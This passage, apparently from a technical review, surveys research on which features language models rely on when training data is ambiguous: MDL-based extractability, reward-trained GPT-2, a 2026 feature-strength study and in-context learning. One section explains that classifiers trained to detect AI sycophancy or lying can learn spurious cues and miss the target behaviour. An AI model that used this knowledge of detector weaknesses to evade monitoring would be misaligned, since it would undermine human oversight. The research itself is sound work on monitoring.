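| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.29 | 0.73 | −0.56 |
| LSTM with GloVe | −0.58 | −0.48 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

The relationship holds for BERT and RoBERTa under every analysis choice. GPT-2's correlation with s-rate* drops from −0.50 to −0.29 and loses statistical significance without the two extreme pairs, although its correlation with the average F-score is strong. T5 has the weakest average-F-score correlation of the four pretrained models, but the strongest correlation of all when the loss curve replaces MDL. These figures are weak grounds for concluding that the hypothesis fits one pretrained model better than another.

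The test set also lacks target-only sentences, because these are often hard to write. A model that accepts only sentences with both the target feature and the cue would therefore get a perfect score. In the agreement example, such a model would reject "The piano teacher of the lawyers wounds the handyman", which is grammatical but has a plural noun before the verb. The LSTM in the synthetic experiment made this kind of error. Strictly, s-rate* measures the evidence a model needs to stop treating the cue as sufficient, although Lovering and colleagues interpret it as the evidence a model needs to infer that the target feature alone predicts the label.

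### When the target wins without counterexamples

When the target feature was easier to extract than the cue, the fine-tuned models classified cue-only sentences correctly even at a counterexample rate of 0%. At that rate, a rule based on either feature fit all the training labels, but the models' answers did not appear to depend on the cue.

A cue can be harder to extract than the feature it accompanies, as with the cue "the verb agrees with the nearest noun". In the training data, the verb of every grammatical sentence agrees with both its subject and the noun just before the verb. BERT needs 113 bits for subject agreement and 305 for nearest-noun agreement, even though the nearest-noun cue looks simpler to a person reading from left to right. Presumably the difference comes from pretraining. English verbs agree with their subjects, so tracking this agreement helps a model predict missing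 words, while tracking agreement with an intervening noun helps little.

A likely mechanism is that fine-tuning changes the weights in whatever way reduces errors fastest. If the model can detect the target feature after a few dozen examples, it soon labels the training data correctly and then gains almost nothing from learning the cue. Lovering and colleagues connect their result to earlier work showing that neural networks learn easy examples before hard ones.

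This is the most striking part of the study, but it rests on few cases. For BERT, seven of the 20 pairs have a relative extractability above 1. These include both pairs with the nearly undetectable cue and the one pair with no added cue. The other four have ratios from 1.07 to 2.70. Two of them use versions of the nearest-noun cue, and two use versions of a cue based on particular words in filler-gap sentences.

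### How much the cue explains by itself

In BERT, the order of the pairs by ratio depends mostly on the cue, because the cues' codelengths range from 12 to 3,421 bits and the targets' only from 93 to 443. The rank correlation between the cue's MDL and the ratio, calculated from the published codelengths, is 0.93 for BERT, 0.95 for RoBERTa and 0.82 for T5.

In three of the pretrained models, the cue's codelength alone predicts s-rate* almost as well as the ratio does. Adding the target's codelength changes the correlation from −0.71 to −0.82 in BERT, from −0.45 to −0.50 in GPT-2, and from −0.73 to −0.74 in RoBERTa. For RoBERTa, the data would support the simpler statement that a model abandons a cue sooner if it is hard to detect.

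T5 shows the opposite pattern. After the filter, its average F-score has a correlation of −0.91 with the target's codelength, 0.04 with the cue's and 0.57 with the ratio, so the target's codelength alone predicts T5's behaviour much better than relative extractability does. But the target's codelength also nearly identifies the grammatical rule. Leaving aside the pair without an added cue, it is 149 to 201 bits for agreement, 245 to 286 for polarity and 321 to 537 for filler-gap sentences. The correlation could therefore arise if T5 did best on agreement and worst on filler-gap sentences for any reason, including the length or vocabulary of the templates.

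The ratio predicts reasonably well in all four pretrained models, whereas the cue's codelength alone fails in T5 and the target's alone fails in RoBERTa. The difference between the codelengths predicts as well as the ratio or better. Its correlation with BERT's average F-score is 0.96, against 0.79 for the ratio, possibly because the ratio exaggerates small differences between very easy cues. Reducing a cue's codelength from 28 bits to 14 halves the ratio, but a model learns either cue almost immediately.

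### Comparisons between models

Lovering and colleagues' correlations compare pairs of features within one model, so they do not establish that the same ratio corresponds to the same number of counterexamples in every model. T5 is evidence against that, because it needed more counterexamples than BERT even though its ratios are generally higher, which should mean it needs fewer. T5's median ratio across the 20 pairs is 0.69, compared with BERT's 0.54, and its lowest is 0.19, while six of BERT's are 0.1 or less.

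The training set-up may be at fault. Lovering and colleagues had trouble fine-tuning T5 to output text, as it did in pretraining, so they added a classification layer instead. They warn against concluding that T5 needs more data in general.

The comparison between BERT and RoBERTa is more favourable to the ratio. RoBERTa's codelengths are far shorter than BERT's, at 8 to 21 bits for the target features, yet the two models performed about equally well. Their median ratios are nearly identical, at 0.53 and 0.54. These results fit the view that relative extractability matters and absolute extractability does not, but two models are not enough to establish it.

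### What seven rates and 20 templates can show

The s-rate* is only an upper limit on the real threshold. If a model fails at 20% and succeeds at 50%, its s-rate* is 50%, but the real threshold could be anywhere between roughly 400 and 1,000 sentences out of 2,000. At the lower end, the step from 0.1% to 1% is an increase from two sentences to 20. With only seven possible values for 20 pairs, many pairs must share a value. The measure can separate pairs that need almost no counterexamples from pairs that need hundreds, but it cannot give a formula for the number required.

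Three seeds are also few for estimating this kind of threshold. If these runs varied nearly as much as McCoy and colleagues' 100 runs did on subject-object swaps, different seeds could shift a pair's s-rate* by a step or more.

The correlations are imprecise because they are based on only 20 pairs. If the pairs were independent, a standard approximation would give a 95% confidence interval from about −0.6 to −0.9 for BERT's −0.82, and from about −0.3 to −0.9 for T5's −0.67. But the pairs come from only three grammatical rules, many differ only in the cue, and some are simpler and harder versions of the same pair, so the true uncertainty is larger. A stronger test would use dozens of unrelated target features, so that differences between the grammatical rules could not be mistaken for effects of extractability.

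The results for the LSTM with GloVe vectors are weak evidence either way. It learned only 11 of the 20 target tasks, and for most of those it needed a counterexample rate of 50%. Its s-rate* therefore hardly varies, and no tested rate meets the definition for the nine tasks it never learned. With so little variation, a few pairs determine the correlation, which may be why it changes from −0.58 to 0.02 when the loss curve replaces MDL as the measure of extractability. The codelengths for the target features, which range from 946 to 5,872 bits, are also hard to interpret, because a long codelength for a feature that a network fails to learn mostly reflects confident wrong guesses. Lovering and colleagues treat this model as a baseline and do not count it as support.

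### Is the predictor independent of the outcome?

The prediction is less impressive because the predictor and the outcome come from similar measurements. The target's MDL comes from fine-tuning the whole model to separate cue-only sentences from sentences with both features. To find s-rate*, Lovering and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on sentences from the same templates and checked whether it could separate the same two groups. A contrast that takes many examples to learn in one experiment will probably take many in the other, whatever the model's vectors contained before fine-tuning.

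When the target's MDL is measured, the cue is present in every sentence and so gives no help, whereas in fine-tuning the model can reduce its errors by learning the cue first. The hypothesis is about the effect of this competition between features, and the results could have contradicted it. The circularity objection applies less to the cue's MDL, which is measured by separating cue-only sentences from sentences with neither feature. Both groups have the label 0 in fine-tuning, so the model never trains on that contrast. Circularity is therefore a smaller problem for BERT and RoBERTa, where the cue's MDL is the stronger predictor, than for T5, where the target's MDL is.

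Lovering and colleagues conclude that probing classifiers can measure a pretrained model's inductive biases, but their experiments support this only for codelengths from full fine-tuning. Probes traditionally use frozen features, as *SocioProbe* (2022) notes, and an MDL value depends on the probe as well as the model, according to *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the field. A frozen probe could therefore rank the same features differently.

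Later researchers have sometimes overlooked this distinction. *MultiContrievers* (2024), a study of document retrieval models, treats it as established that extractability measured by MDL predicts reliance on shortcuts, based partly on Lovering and colleagues' result. It measures extractability from the vectors that a retrieval model produces for documents, as a compression ratio (the uncompressed codelength divided by the compressed one). This measure may well predict reliance on shortcuts, but the 2021 experiments did not test it.

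The measurement has limited value as a practical forecast. Both codelengths require cue-only sentences, and anyone who has these can fine-tune the model on the ambiguous data and test it directly on those sentences. This takes one training run, or a few to average out chance, while each codelength requires a new run for every block of data. The ratio is more useful for explaining why a model follows one cue and ignores another, though Lovering and colleagues state that they have not shown the relationship to be causal.

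### Can an easy feature hide a harder one?

Lovering and colleagues found that a model could learn either feature when it was the only one that fitted the labels, but often did not use the harder feature when both fitted. They infer that an easy feature can keep a model from using a harder one. People generally value fine-tuning because it lets a model learn new features that a task requires, but they infer that it may not have this effect if the needed feature is not extractable enough after pretraining.

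The comparison between training sets supports the first part of this. If BERT learns a rule of grammar from one set of 2,000 sentences but does not use it after training on another, the cause cannot be a lack of capacity. Someone who saw only the second model might wrongly conclude that BERT does not encode the rule at all.

The second part needs qualification. All four pretrained models reached an F-score above 0.99 on all 20 pairs at some tested rate, so no cue appears to have permanently kept them from learning the target feature, though a test without target-only sentences can't fully confirm this. The low codelengths also come from fine-tuning itself, so fine-tuning can bring out these features quickly when nothing competes with them. The experiments show that models can fail to learn a feature while an easier one already fits the labels.

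Lovering and colleagues derive from this a standard for probing studies, which usually report that a feature is detectable without saying how detectable it must be to matter. They propose calling a feature sufficiently encoded if it is as available to the model as the surface features of the text. BERT's accuracy of over 99% on every target feature is not enough to meet this standard, because only seven of its 20 targets had a shorter codelength than the competing cue. When polarity was paired with singular nouns, the target needed almost 20 times as many bits as the cue.

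## Does the prediction hold for reinforcement learning and for newer models?

Lovering and colleagues fine-tuned their models on labelled sentences, but developers of chat models usually add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes text, receives a numerical reward, and is trained to produce text that gets higher rewards. In GPT-2, relative extractability predicts the results of reinforcement learning too. For newer models, a 2026 study of 37 features found that which of two competing features wins is usually predictable, but that probes on frozen vectors predict the results of fine-tuning only roughly.

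### GPT-2 trained with rewards

Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, had GPT-2 continue film reviews from the website IMDb. Each prompt was 16 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and GPT-2 wrote the next 48. If the prompt had the target feature, positive text earned the higher reward, and otherwise negative text did. Ordinary GPT-2 tends to write positive text, so they started from a version that had already trained on IMDb reviews and did not have this tendency. The reward was:

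*R*(*x*, *y*) = *M*(*x* + *y*) if the prompt has the target feature, and −*M*(*x* + *y*) if it does not

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the continuation, and *x* + *y* is the two joined together. *M* is a score from a separate sentiment classifier, which is higher for more positive text. Cruz and colleagues rescaled the reward to between 0 and 1 and trained GPT-2 with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that makes well-rewarded text more probable while limiting how much the model changes in each step. GPT-2 gets no labels, so it has to learn from the rewards alone that the right tone depends on the prompt.

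Most of the features are short prefixes. Cruz and colleagues measured their extractability as Lovering and colleagues had done, and averaged over five random seeds:

| Target feature | Cue | Target, bits | Cue, bits | Relative extractability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces in the first 11 tokens | Prefix "-" | 907 | 171 | 0.19 |
| Rating of at least 6 out of 10 | The word "review" after the rating | 207 | 117 | 0.57 |
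| "Film review" instead of "movie review" | "A" before it | 174 | 113 | 0.65 |
| Prefix contains "$", after any "#" | Prefix contains "#" | 127 | 169 | 1.33 |
| Prefix contains "$", before any "#" | Prefix contains "#" | 107 | 169 | 1.58 |
| Prefix "-" | Even number of spaces in the first 11 tokens | 159 | 897 | 5.64 |

When the training data had no counterexamples, average reward rose with relative extractability on test prompts that contained only one of the two features. Prefixes also made it easy to create target-only prompts, which were missing from Lovering and colleagues' tests on English sentences.

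Counterexamples had the expected effect on cue-only prompts. Reward was high for the most extractable targets at every counterexample rate. A high reward required a rate of 1% for the "film" target (about 250 of the 24,576 training prompts), 5% for the rating (about 1,200), and 50% for the number of spaces (about 12,300). The targets fall in the same order as their ratios in the table.

But the 50% figure is misleading. At that rate, half the training prompts have only the cue and a quarter have neither feature, so negative text is correct for three-quarters of them. Cruz and colleagues found that the reward on prompts with both features dropped sharply, and suggest that GPT-2 had learned to write negative text regardless of the prompt. Such a model would earn a high reward on cue-only prompts without detecting the target. The "film" and rating pairs are better evidence that a less extractable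 target needs more counterexamples, but their ratios are similar.

Results on target-only prompts were mixed. With the prefix "-" as the target, GPT-2 earned a high reward on them even without counterexamples. With the rating as the target, the reward rose as the training data included more counterexamples. For most of the other pairs, counterexamples did not reliably help. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the rating was easier because both the rating and its cue correspond to particular tokens in particular places. In the other tasks, GPT-2 may have learned a separate response to each of the three kinds of training prompt, none of which covers a target-only prompt. Lovering and colleagues' LSTM had the same difficulty with sequences of numbers.

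Cruz and colleagues also discarded runs in which GPT-2 failed to earn a high reward on prompts with neither feature. They argue that developers would not use such a model either, since its training had not converged on a good solution. However, this filter removes a model that always writes positive text and keeps one that always writes negative text, so the reported averages can still include one kind of failed run.

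They found the same relationship between extractability and reward in four tasks based on toxicity instead of sentiment, and in GPT-2 large, although they had to use the smaller model's codelengths for it. They also trained a small transformer, with 15 million parameters, on the four number-sequence targets from 2021. It received ten digits and had to write five more, in increasing order if the target was present and in decreasing order if not. The ratios were 1.01, 0.53, 0.42 and 0.29, a much more useful spread than in 2021. With 10% counterexamples, the transformer earned more than 0.9 of the maximum reward for the easiest target ("the sequence contains a 1"), but did not earn a high reward on cue-only and target-only sequences for the hardest ("the first and last digits are equal").

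These experiments also weaken the objection that the 2021 result is circular. Cruz and colleagues measured extractability with classification but tested the model on the text it wrote after training with rewards. Extractability still predicted the test results, even though the two measurements had less in common than in the 2021 work.

### One strength for each feature

The 2026 feature-strength study used newer models and many more pairs. A person designed the experiments, and an automated research system from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, did part of the work. The 37 features cover a text's surface (all capitals, source code, a planted word such as "walnut"), style (formal, emotional, hedged) and content (false claims, harmful advice, sycophantic replies).

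In one example, a classifier is trained to distinguish Spanish code from English prose, so language and the presence of code both fit all the labels. It is then tested on Spanish prose and English code. The test shows which feature the classifier relies on, and neither is treated as the intended one.

The 37 features give 666 pairs, and 663 of them allow all four combinations. The study ran each of these in both orientations, adding, for example, a contest of English code against Spanish prose, for a total of 1,326 contests. The main model was Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, using the same topics for both classes, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that each passage had the intended features.

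The study compared three classifiers:

- **Fine-tuning:** Training adjusts all of Qwen's weights, and the model answers "X" or "Y" to a question about the passage.
- **Passage probe:** A linear probe uses the frozen model's vectors, averaged over all the tokens in the passage.
- **Answer-token probe:** A linear probe uses the frozen model's vector at the last token of the question, where the model is about to answer.

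The result of a contest is a margin, the average log-odds (in nats) in favour of one feature over the other on the two kinds of test passage. A margin of 1 nat corresponds to odds of about 2.7 to 1, and 5 nats to about 150 to 1.

The study then gave each feature a single number, its strength, chosen so that the differences between strengths fit the margins as closely as possible:

margin of A over B ≈ strength of A − strength of B

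The strengths work like chess ratings, and the difference between two of them predicts the margin. Suppose language has a strength of 9, code 4 and hedging 1 (invented numbers). Language should then beat code by 5 nats and hedging by 8, and code should beat hedging by 3. If the outcome depended on something particular to each pair, no set of 37 strengths would fit the results well.

To test the ratings, the study left out one pair at a time, fitted the strengths to the remaining pairs, and predicted the winner of the omitted pair. The prediction was correct for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes. Passage length predicted only 53% of winners, topic 50%, and a model based on word counts about 67%. The contests were also consistent with one another, in that when one feature beat a second and the second beat a third, the first also beat the third in 98.4% of cases with fine-tuning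 and 99.7% with probes.

This prediction differs in kind from Lovering and colleagues'. A feature's strength comes from the results of its other contests, so a new feature has no strength until someone has trained classifiers on it. The 92.4% figure shows that fine-tuning favours some features consistently, but not that measurements of the pretrained model could have predicted which ones. To investigate that, the study looked at how far each feature moves the model's vectors.

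### Why a linear probe follows the larger difference

For each feature, the study subtracted the average vector of passages without the feature from the average vector of passages with it, keeping the other feature balanced. These mean activation differences describe the features' strengths in the passage probe well, and a short calculation shows why.

Call the differences for two features **a** and **b**, and let **m** be the average vector of all four kinds of passage. Suppose that the features simply add up, so that having feature A moves the vector by **a**/2 from the average and lacking it moves the vector by −**a**/2, and likewise for B. The training data contains only passages with both features or neither, so the averages of the two classes are:

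- both features: **m** + (**a** + **b**)/2
- neither feature: **m** − (**a** + **b**)/2

A simple linear probe scores a passage by how far it lies along the line from one class average to the other. The direction of that line is **a** + **b**, and the boundary is at **m**. A test passage with A but not B lies on average at **m** + (**a** − **b**)/2, so its score is:

½(**a** − **b**) · (**a** + **b**) = ½(|**a**|² − |**b**|²)

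The terms that contain both **a** and **b** cancel. If **a** is longer than **b**, the score is positive and the probe puts the passage in the class that had both features, which is the answer that follows A. A passage with B but not A gets the negative of that score, so the probe follows A there too.

For example, let **a** = (3, 0) and **b** = (1, 2). The probe's direction is (4, 2), and a passage with only A differs from the average by (1, −1), so its score is 4 − 2 = 2. The squared lengths of **a** and **b** are 9 and 5, and half their difference is also 2.

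The score is the difference between ½|**a**|² and ½|**b**|², each of which depends on only one feature. The ratings assume this form, so they should work well for linear probes. The calculation also shows that the orientation of the training data should not matter. If every training passage has exactly one of the features, the probe's direction is **a** − **b** and a test passage with both lies at (**a** + **b**)/2 from the average, so their dot product gives the same score.

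The result is exact for a classifier that assigns each passage to the nearest class average. It is approximate for the study's probes, which were logistic classifiers with strong regularisation (a penalty on large weights). Real features also do not add up perfectly. If the vectors vary more in some directions than in others, the lengths must be measured relative to that variation.

A model can therefore favor the feature that moves the vectors more, even if a probe could detect the competing feature perfectly on its own. High probing accuracy was also a poor guide to feature use in the 2021 experiments.

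### Where fine-tuning departs from the probe

The passage probe and fine-tuning agree only partly on which features are strong. The rank correlation between the two methods' feature strengths is 0.63 across the 37 features, compared with 0.87 for an earlier set of 21. The methods disagree most on the newer features, which are mostly planted marks and safety-related content.

Planted marks such as a random string of characters have a much stronger effect in fine-tuning than their mean activation differences would suggest. One likely reason is that a single odd word hardly changes an average over a whole passage, but fine-tuning can adjust the model's attention to pick that word out.

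The activation difference at the answer token has a rank correlation of 0.85 with a feature's strength in fine-tuning, compared with 0.63 for the difference averaged over the passage. By that token, the model's attention has already collected information from the passage, which may include a rare but distinctive mark. In three other models, answer-token probes also matched Qwen3-1.7B's fine-tuning ranking better than passage probes did (0.86 to 0.89, against 0.65 to 0.71).

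In fine-tuning, the way two features are paired also sometimes affects which one the model learns, contrary to the rule that orientation should not matter. The fine-tuned model learned to classify by mood when the classes were confident, happy passages and hedged, sad ones, but by confidence when they were confident, sad passages and hedged, happy ones. Most pairs did not behave this way. Those that did usually involved features whose activation differences were correlated, but the study found no rule that identified them in advance.

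Fine-tuning is also more sensitive than the probe to how strongly a passage shows a feature. Rewriting passages to strengthen the losing feature, for example by making every sentence of a dishonest passage false, moved the fine-tuned model's margin by about 3.7 nats on average and the probe's by only 0.22. The rewrites reversed 58% of the near-ties in fine-tuning but only one of the 663 probe contests. Naming a feature in the instructions also affected the fine-tuned model much more than the probe.

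When two features had similar strengths, the results were unreliable in another way. About 40% of these fine-tuning runs ended with a model that gave the same answer to almost every passage and so used neither feature. In other cases, training again on the same data changed which feature the model used. As with BERT's runs on MNLI, chance can decide the outcome when training doesn't strongly favor either feature.

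### Did the 2021 study really use a probe?

The disagreement between frozen probes and fine-tuning seems to conflict with Lovering and colleagues' conclusion that probing can measure a model's inductive biases. But they measured extractability by fine-tuning the whole model, and a measurement made this way can pick up a planted word as easily as ordinary fine-tuning does. This probably explains part of the discrepancy and would also help explain why the same method worked for Cruz and colleagues.

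Part of the passage probe's weakness comes from averaging, and freezing the model is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The activation difference at the answer token also comes from a frozen model, but it correlates at 0.85 with fine-tuning strength. A measurement can therefore predict fine-tuning fairly well without changing any weights, if it uses the right vectors.

The studies also measured different things. Description length depends on how quickly a classifier learns a feature, while the activation difference depends on how far the feature moves the vectors. BERT's 2021 correlation of −0.82 is between a ratio of codelengths and the number of counterexamples needed, across 20 pairs, whereas the 2026 correlations are between two rankings of 37 features. The difference between 0.82 and 0.63 therefore doesn't measure how much freezing weakens the correlation.

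The feature-strength study did not calculate description lengths. A direct test would calculate them for all 37 features, once with frozen vectors and once with full fine-tuning, and compare both sets with the strengths from the contests. If only the description lengths from full fine-tuning predicted the winners well, the 2021 result would be about how fast a model learns a feature rather than what a conventional probe can extract from its vectors.

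### Larger models and other kinds of training

The rankings carry over well to other models. In a comparison on 100 pairs, the probe ranking from Qwen3-1.7B had a rank correlation of 0.98 to 0.99 with those from four larger models. The correlations for fine-tuning were somewhat lower:

| Model | Parameters | Correlation with Qwen3-1.7B's fine-tuning ranking |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 | 7 billion | 0.87 |
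| Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | 0.86 |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 0.92 |
| Qwen3 | 32 billion | 0.82 |

The largest model has the lowest figure, so the ranking might change with size, but the uncertainty is too large to be sure. The ranking is not specific to Qwen, since it also appears in OLMo and Llama, which come from different developers and were trained on different text.

The prediction also holds for several other kinds of training. A reward model learns to score responses from examples of which response people prefer. When the better responses in its training data also differed in style, the reward model followed the same ranking of features as the classifiers, and a strong style feature could outweigh quality. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model directly on the preferred and rejected responses, without a reward model. When two features clearly differed in strength,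 DPO favoured the same one as ordinary fine-tuning.

The study also trained models to behave differently on the two classes, for example by writing cheerfully in response to one and gloomily in response to the other. In every clearly separated pair, the models' behaviour on test passages followed the feature the classifier had learned. On a scale from −1 (always the other feature) to 1 (always the classifier's feature), the average was 0.81 for ordinary fine-tuning and 0.80 for DPO. The scores for safety-related behaviours were 0.83 for refusing a request, 0.60 for caution and 0.56 for disclosure.

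The results are encouraging, but most of the behavioural tests used the earlier set of 21 features and pairs with a large difference in strength, where the winner should be easiest to predict. A less selective test, on 100 pairs with the question in a chat format, gave the same winner in 91. The ranking worked less well when six features competed at once instead of two, and real training data usually contains many more than two. The study did not test reinforcement learning, so the evidence for that still comes from GPT-2 and a small transformer.

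### Why lying is a weak feature

Leetspeak (writing "l33t" for "leet") and the language of the text were among the strongest features. Lying, harmfulness, sycophancy and a writer's references to being an AI were among the weakest. In probes, lying, sycophancy and AI self-reference ranked near the bottom at every layer, while the rank of harmfulness varied more.

In one contest, the training passages were either emotional and false, or flat in tone and truthful. One test passage was flat in tone, but every sentence in it was false. It attributed the tides to clockwork engines under the Atlantic. The classifier labelled this passage "not emotional" with a margin of 5.6 nats.

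This matters for classifiers meant to detect misbehaviour by AI systems. Suppose a developer trains a sycophancy classifier only on examples from conversations in which the user was seeking validation. The classifier may learn to recognise that kind of user and then miss sycophantic replies to everyone else. Similarly, if the training data comes from a special pipeline, the classifier may learn to recognise the pipeline's style.

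These features were weak partly because the model was small. In Qwen3.6-27B, which has about 16 times as many parameters, all the safety-related features were stronger under fine-tuning, especially harmfulness. A likely reason is that recognising a false claim takes factual knowledge, which a small model has less of. The other features gained less, and the probes generally improved less.

The study's author puts the chance that the overall story is correct at around 80%, and thinks it more likely than not that at least one of the conclusions is wrong. They reviewed the experiments mainly by reading the write-ups and checking that the code reproduced the main numbers, but did not review the code in detail. They are most concerned about the data, which language models wrote and labelled and which they only spot-checked.

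A flaw in the data could affect the ranking as well as the smaller tests. If Claude Haiku wrote unmistakably emotional passages but only subtly sycophantic ones, sycophancy's low strength would partly reflect how Haiku wrote the passages. The intensity experiment partly addresses this concern, since more extreme versions rarely reversed a decisive contest. The general finding that contests are consistent is based on 663 pairs and is probably more reliable than the rank of any single feature.

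### Ambiguous examples in a prompt

Users can also give a language model a few labelled examples in the prompt and ask it to label a new one. This is called in-context learning, and it leaves the model's weights unchanged. The examples can be ambiguous in the same way as fine-tuning data.

In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) prompted GPT-3 with sets of 16 examples, labelled 0 or 1, in which two features predicted the label equally well. For instance, every example labelled 1 was a positive film review and every example labelled 0 was a negative restaurant review. They then tested the model on 1,200 texts for which the two features predicted different labels.

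They used two versions of GPT-3: Davinci, a base model, and Text-Davinci-002, which had further training to follow instructions. Both strongly preferred sentiment to alternatives such as length, punctuation or the presence of the word "food". On comments labelled for toxicity, neither had a clear preference. The two versions differed on tasks that involve pairs of texts. On MNLI, the natural language inference dataset from McCoy and colleagues' experiments, these percentages of answers followed the competing feature instead of entailment:

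| Competing feature | Davinci | Text-Davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Genre (government or fiction) | 87.9% | 28.7% |
| Genre (government or telephone) | 89.1% | 39.5% |
| Length of the hypothesis | 52.3% | 27.3% |
| Negation in the hypothesis | 41.9% | 34.7% |
| Word overlap | 69.5% | 39.2% |

Davinci mostly followed genre and word overlap, while Text-Davinci-002 followed entailment in every case. Si and colleagues suggest that instruction training had exposed Text-Davinci-002 to similar tasks. The two models also differ in their pretraining data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of instruction training, but it suggests that a model's preference between features can change a good deal after pretraining.

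They also tried to steer the models towards a chosen feature by using label words related to it, describing it in an instruction, explaining each example, or replacing half the examples with counterexamples. These methods usually helped when the model had no strong preference or already favoured the chosen feature. With "government" and "fiction" as labels, the share of Text-Davinci-002's answers that followed genre rose from 28.7% to 95.5%. Word overlap was much harder to teach. Even with eight counterexamples out of 16, the share of answers that followed it rose only from 39.2% to 51.9%, which is about what guessing would produce.

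It is unclear whether extractability can predict these preferences. Si and colleagues remark that it is "not straightforward to extend" the idea to in-context learning. One possibility is to use the online code directly. Given a list of labelled examples, a model assigns a probability to each label based on the examples before it, and summing −log₂ *p* over the labels gives a codelength without any training. But this codelength would also depend on the order of the examples and the choice of label words, because in-context learning is sensitive to both.

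### Can a prompt stand in for fine-tuning?

If in-context learning favoured the same features as fine-tuning, a developer could predict what fine-tuning would teach a model by putting some ambiguous examples in a prompt. The feature-strength study found limited evidence that it does. Over 32 pairs, in-context preferences had a rank correlation of about 0.63 with fine-tuning preferences, which is roughly as good as the passage probe's. However, the in-context margins were about a sixth as large, and Qwen3-1.7B could barely classify from examples in a prompt.

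Other comparisons have found clear differences between in-context learning and fine-tuning. Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, gave Llama3-8B pairs of whole numbers below 100 with the labels "Baz" and "Rud". A straight line through the grid of all possible pairs separated the two labels. With the same examples in the same order, both methods reached similar accuracy but made different mistakes. In-context learning pulled the model's boundary towards the diagonal, as if the label depended on which number was larger. Fine-tuning had less of this effect.

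The order of the examples could also become a cue. When the labels in the prompt strictly alternated, the model gave each pair it was asked to classify the label that came next in the pattern, even if the prompt had shown that pair with the other label. The alternation and the boundary fitted the labels in the prompt equally well, and the model followed the alternation. In ordinary fine-tuning, a model classifies each example separately, so the previous label is not part of the input. Measuring the features inside each example would miss this cue.

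Fine-tuning also separated the model's internal vectors in the middle layers into two groups, one for each label, and much of the other information about the numbers was no longer prominent. In-context learning kept more of the differences between inputs.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, found a larger gap when they taught Gemini 1.5 Flash facts about fictional celebrities. For some celebrities, the name always came before the description in the training data, and the test asked the model to choose the name that matched a description. With the whole dataset in the prompt, the model was almost always right. After fine-tuning, its accuracy was close to zero because it relied on a shortcut, choosing names that had followed descriptions in training, whatever the description in the question. When the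 facts belonged to a larger, connected body of knowledge, fine-tuning did better than chance on reversed questions, though worse than in-context learning.

How closely fine-tuning and in-context learning agree may depend on how much the model has learned. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) taught 18 open models artificial languages, each defined by a precise grammar, from up to 1,024 example strings. They measured whether the two methods led to similar probabilities for the same strings. The probabilities were similar while both methods had learned the language only partly, and diverged as the models learned it better from more examples. In-context performance also varied much more between models, and it changed with the symbols used to write the language, even when the grammar stayed the same. A prompt is therefore more likely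 to usefully predict the result of a short fine-tuning run on little data than that of a long one.

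## Does more pretraining make models prefer linguistic rules?

More pretraining seems to shift RoBERTa towards linguistic rules, but only one model favoured them overall. Warstadt and colleagues fine-tuned 13 versions of RoBERTa on the ambiguous tasks of MSGS, the dataset behind the earlier example of "-ing" verbs and the word "the". Versions pretrained on a billion words or fewer mostly followed the surface cue, even though most of them could detect the linguistic feature when nothing competed with it. RoBERTa-base, the publicly released model, was pretrained on about 30 billion words and leaned towards the linguistic feature. Models that can detect a feature but don't rely on it are a problem for the extractability account, unless features keep getting easier to extract after the models' accuracy at detecting them has stopped rising.

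### Nine features and 20 ambiguous tasks

MSGS has four linguistic features and five surface features:

| Feature | The label is 1 if... | Label 1 | Label 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morphology (linguistic) | the sentence has an irregular past-tense verb | "The cats slept." | "The cats meow." |
| Syntactic category (linguistic) | it has an adjective | "Lincoln was tall." | "Lincoln was president." |
| Syntactic construction (linguistic) | it is a control construction | "Sue is eager to sleep." | "Sue is likely to sleep." |
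| Syntactic position (linguistic) | the main verb is in the "-ing" form | "Cats who eat mice are purring." | "Cats who are eating mice purr." |
| Absolute position (surface) | the first word is "the" | "The cat chased a mouse." | "A cat chased a mouse." |
| Length (surface) | it has more than a set number of words | "The cat chased a mouse." | "The cat meowed." |
| Lexical content (surface) | it contains "the" | "That cat chased the mouse." | "That cat chased a mouse." |
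| Relative position (surface) | "the" comes before "a" | "The cat chased a mouse." | "A cat chased the mouse." |
| Orthography (surface) | it is in title case | "The Cat Chased a Mouse." | "The cat chased a mouse." |

The control construction is the least familiar of these. In "Sue is eager to sleep", Sue is both the one who is eager and the one who would sleep. In "Sue is likely to sleep", "likely" describes the whole event, and Sue is only the sleeper. The sentences differ by only one word, so a classifier has to know how "eager" and "likely" behave.

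Each feature is much narrower than its category. In the morphology task, for example, every sentence has either an irregular past-tense verb or a plural present-tense verb without an ending. Other verb forms would have let a model solve the task by spotting an "-s" or an auxiliary such as "have".

Pairing each linguistic feature with each surface feature gives 20 ambiguous tasks. Warstadt and colleagues generated 50,000 sentences for each task from templates and a vocabulary of more than 3,000 entries. The sentences are grammatical but often odd ("The lawyer was sinking all canoes"). This should not matter, because plausibility is unrelated to any of the nine features.

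When a feature depends on particular words, the test sentences use different words and templates from the fine-tuning sentences. The irregular verbs, adjectives and control predicates in the test sentences never occur in that role in the fine-tuning data. A model that has only memorised that "slept" goes with label 1 will therefore fail on a new irregular verb. To succeed, it needs to have learned from pretraining that the two verbs have something in common.

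MSGS also has nine control tasks, one for each feature, in which the label depends on that feature alone. ("Control" here does not refer to the control construction.) These tasks test whether a model can detect each feature, because its choice between two features is little evidence of a preference if it can detect only one. Warstadt and colleagues considered other linguistic features, including whether a sentence contains a pair of antonyms, but dropped that one because only RoBERTa-base could solve its control task.

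### The linguistic bias score

The score for an ambiguous task is the Matthews correlation between the model's answers and the linguistic labels on the disambiguating test:

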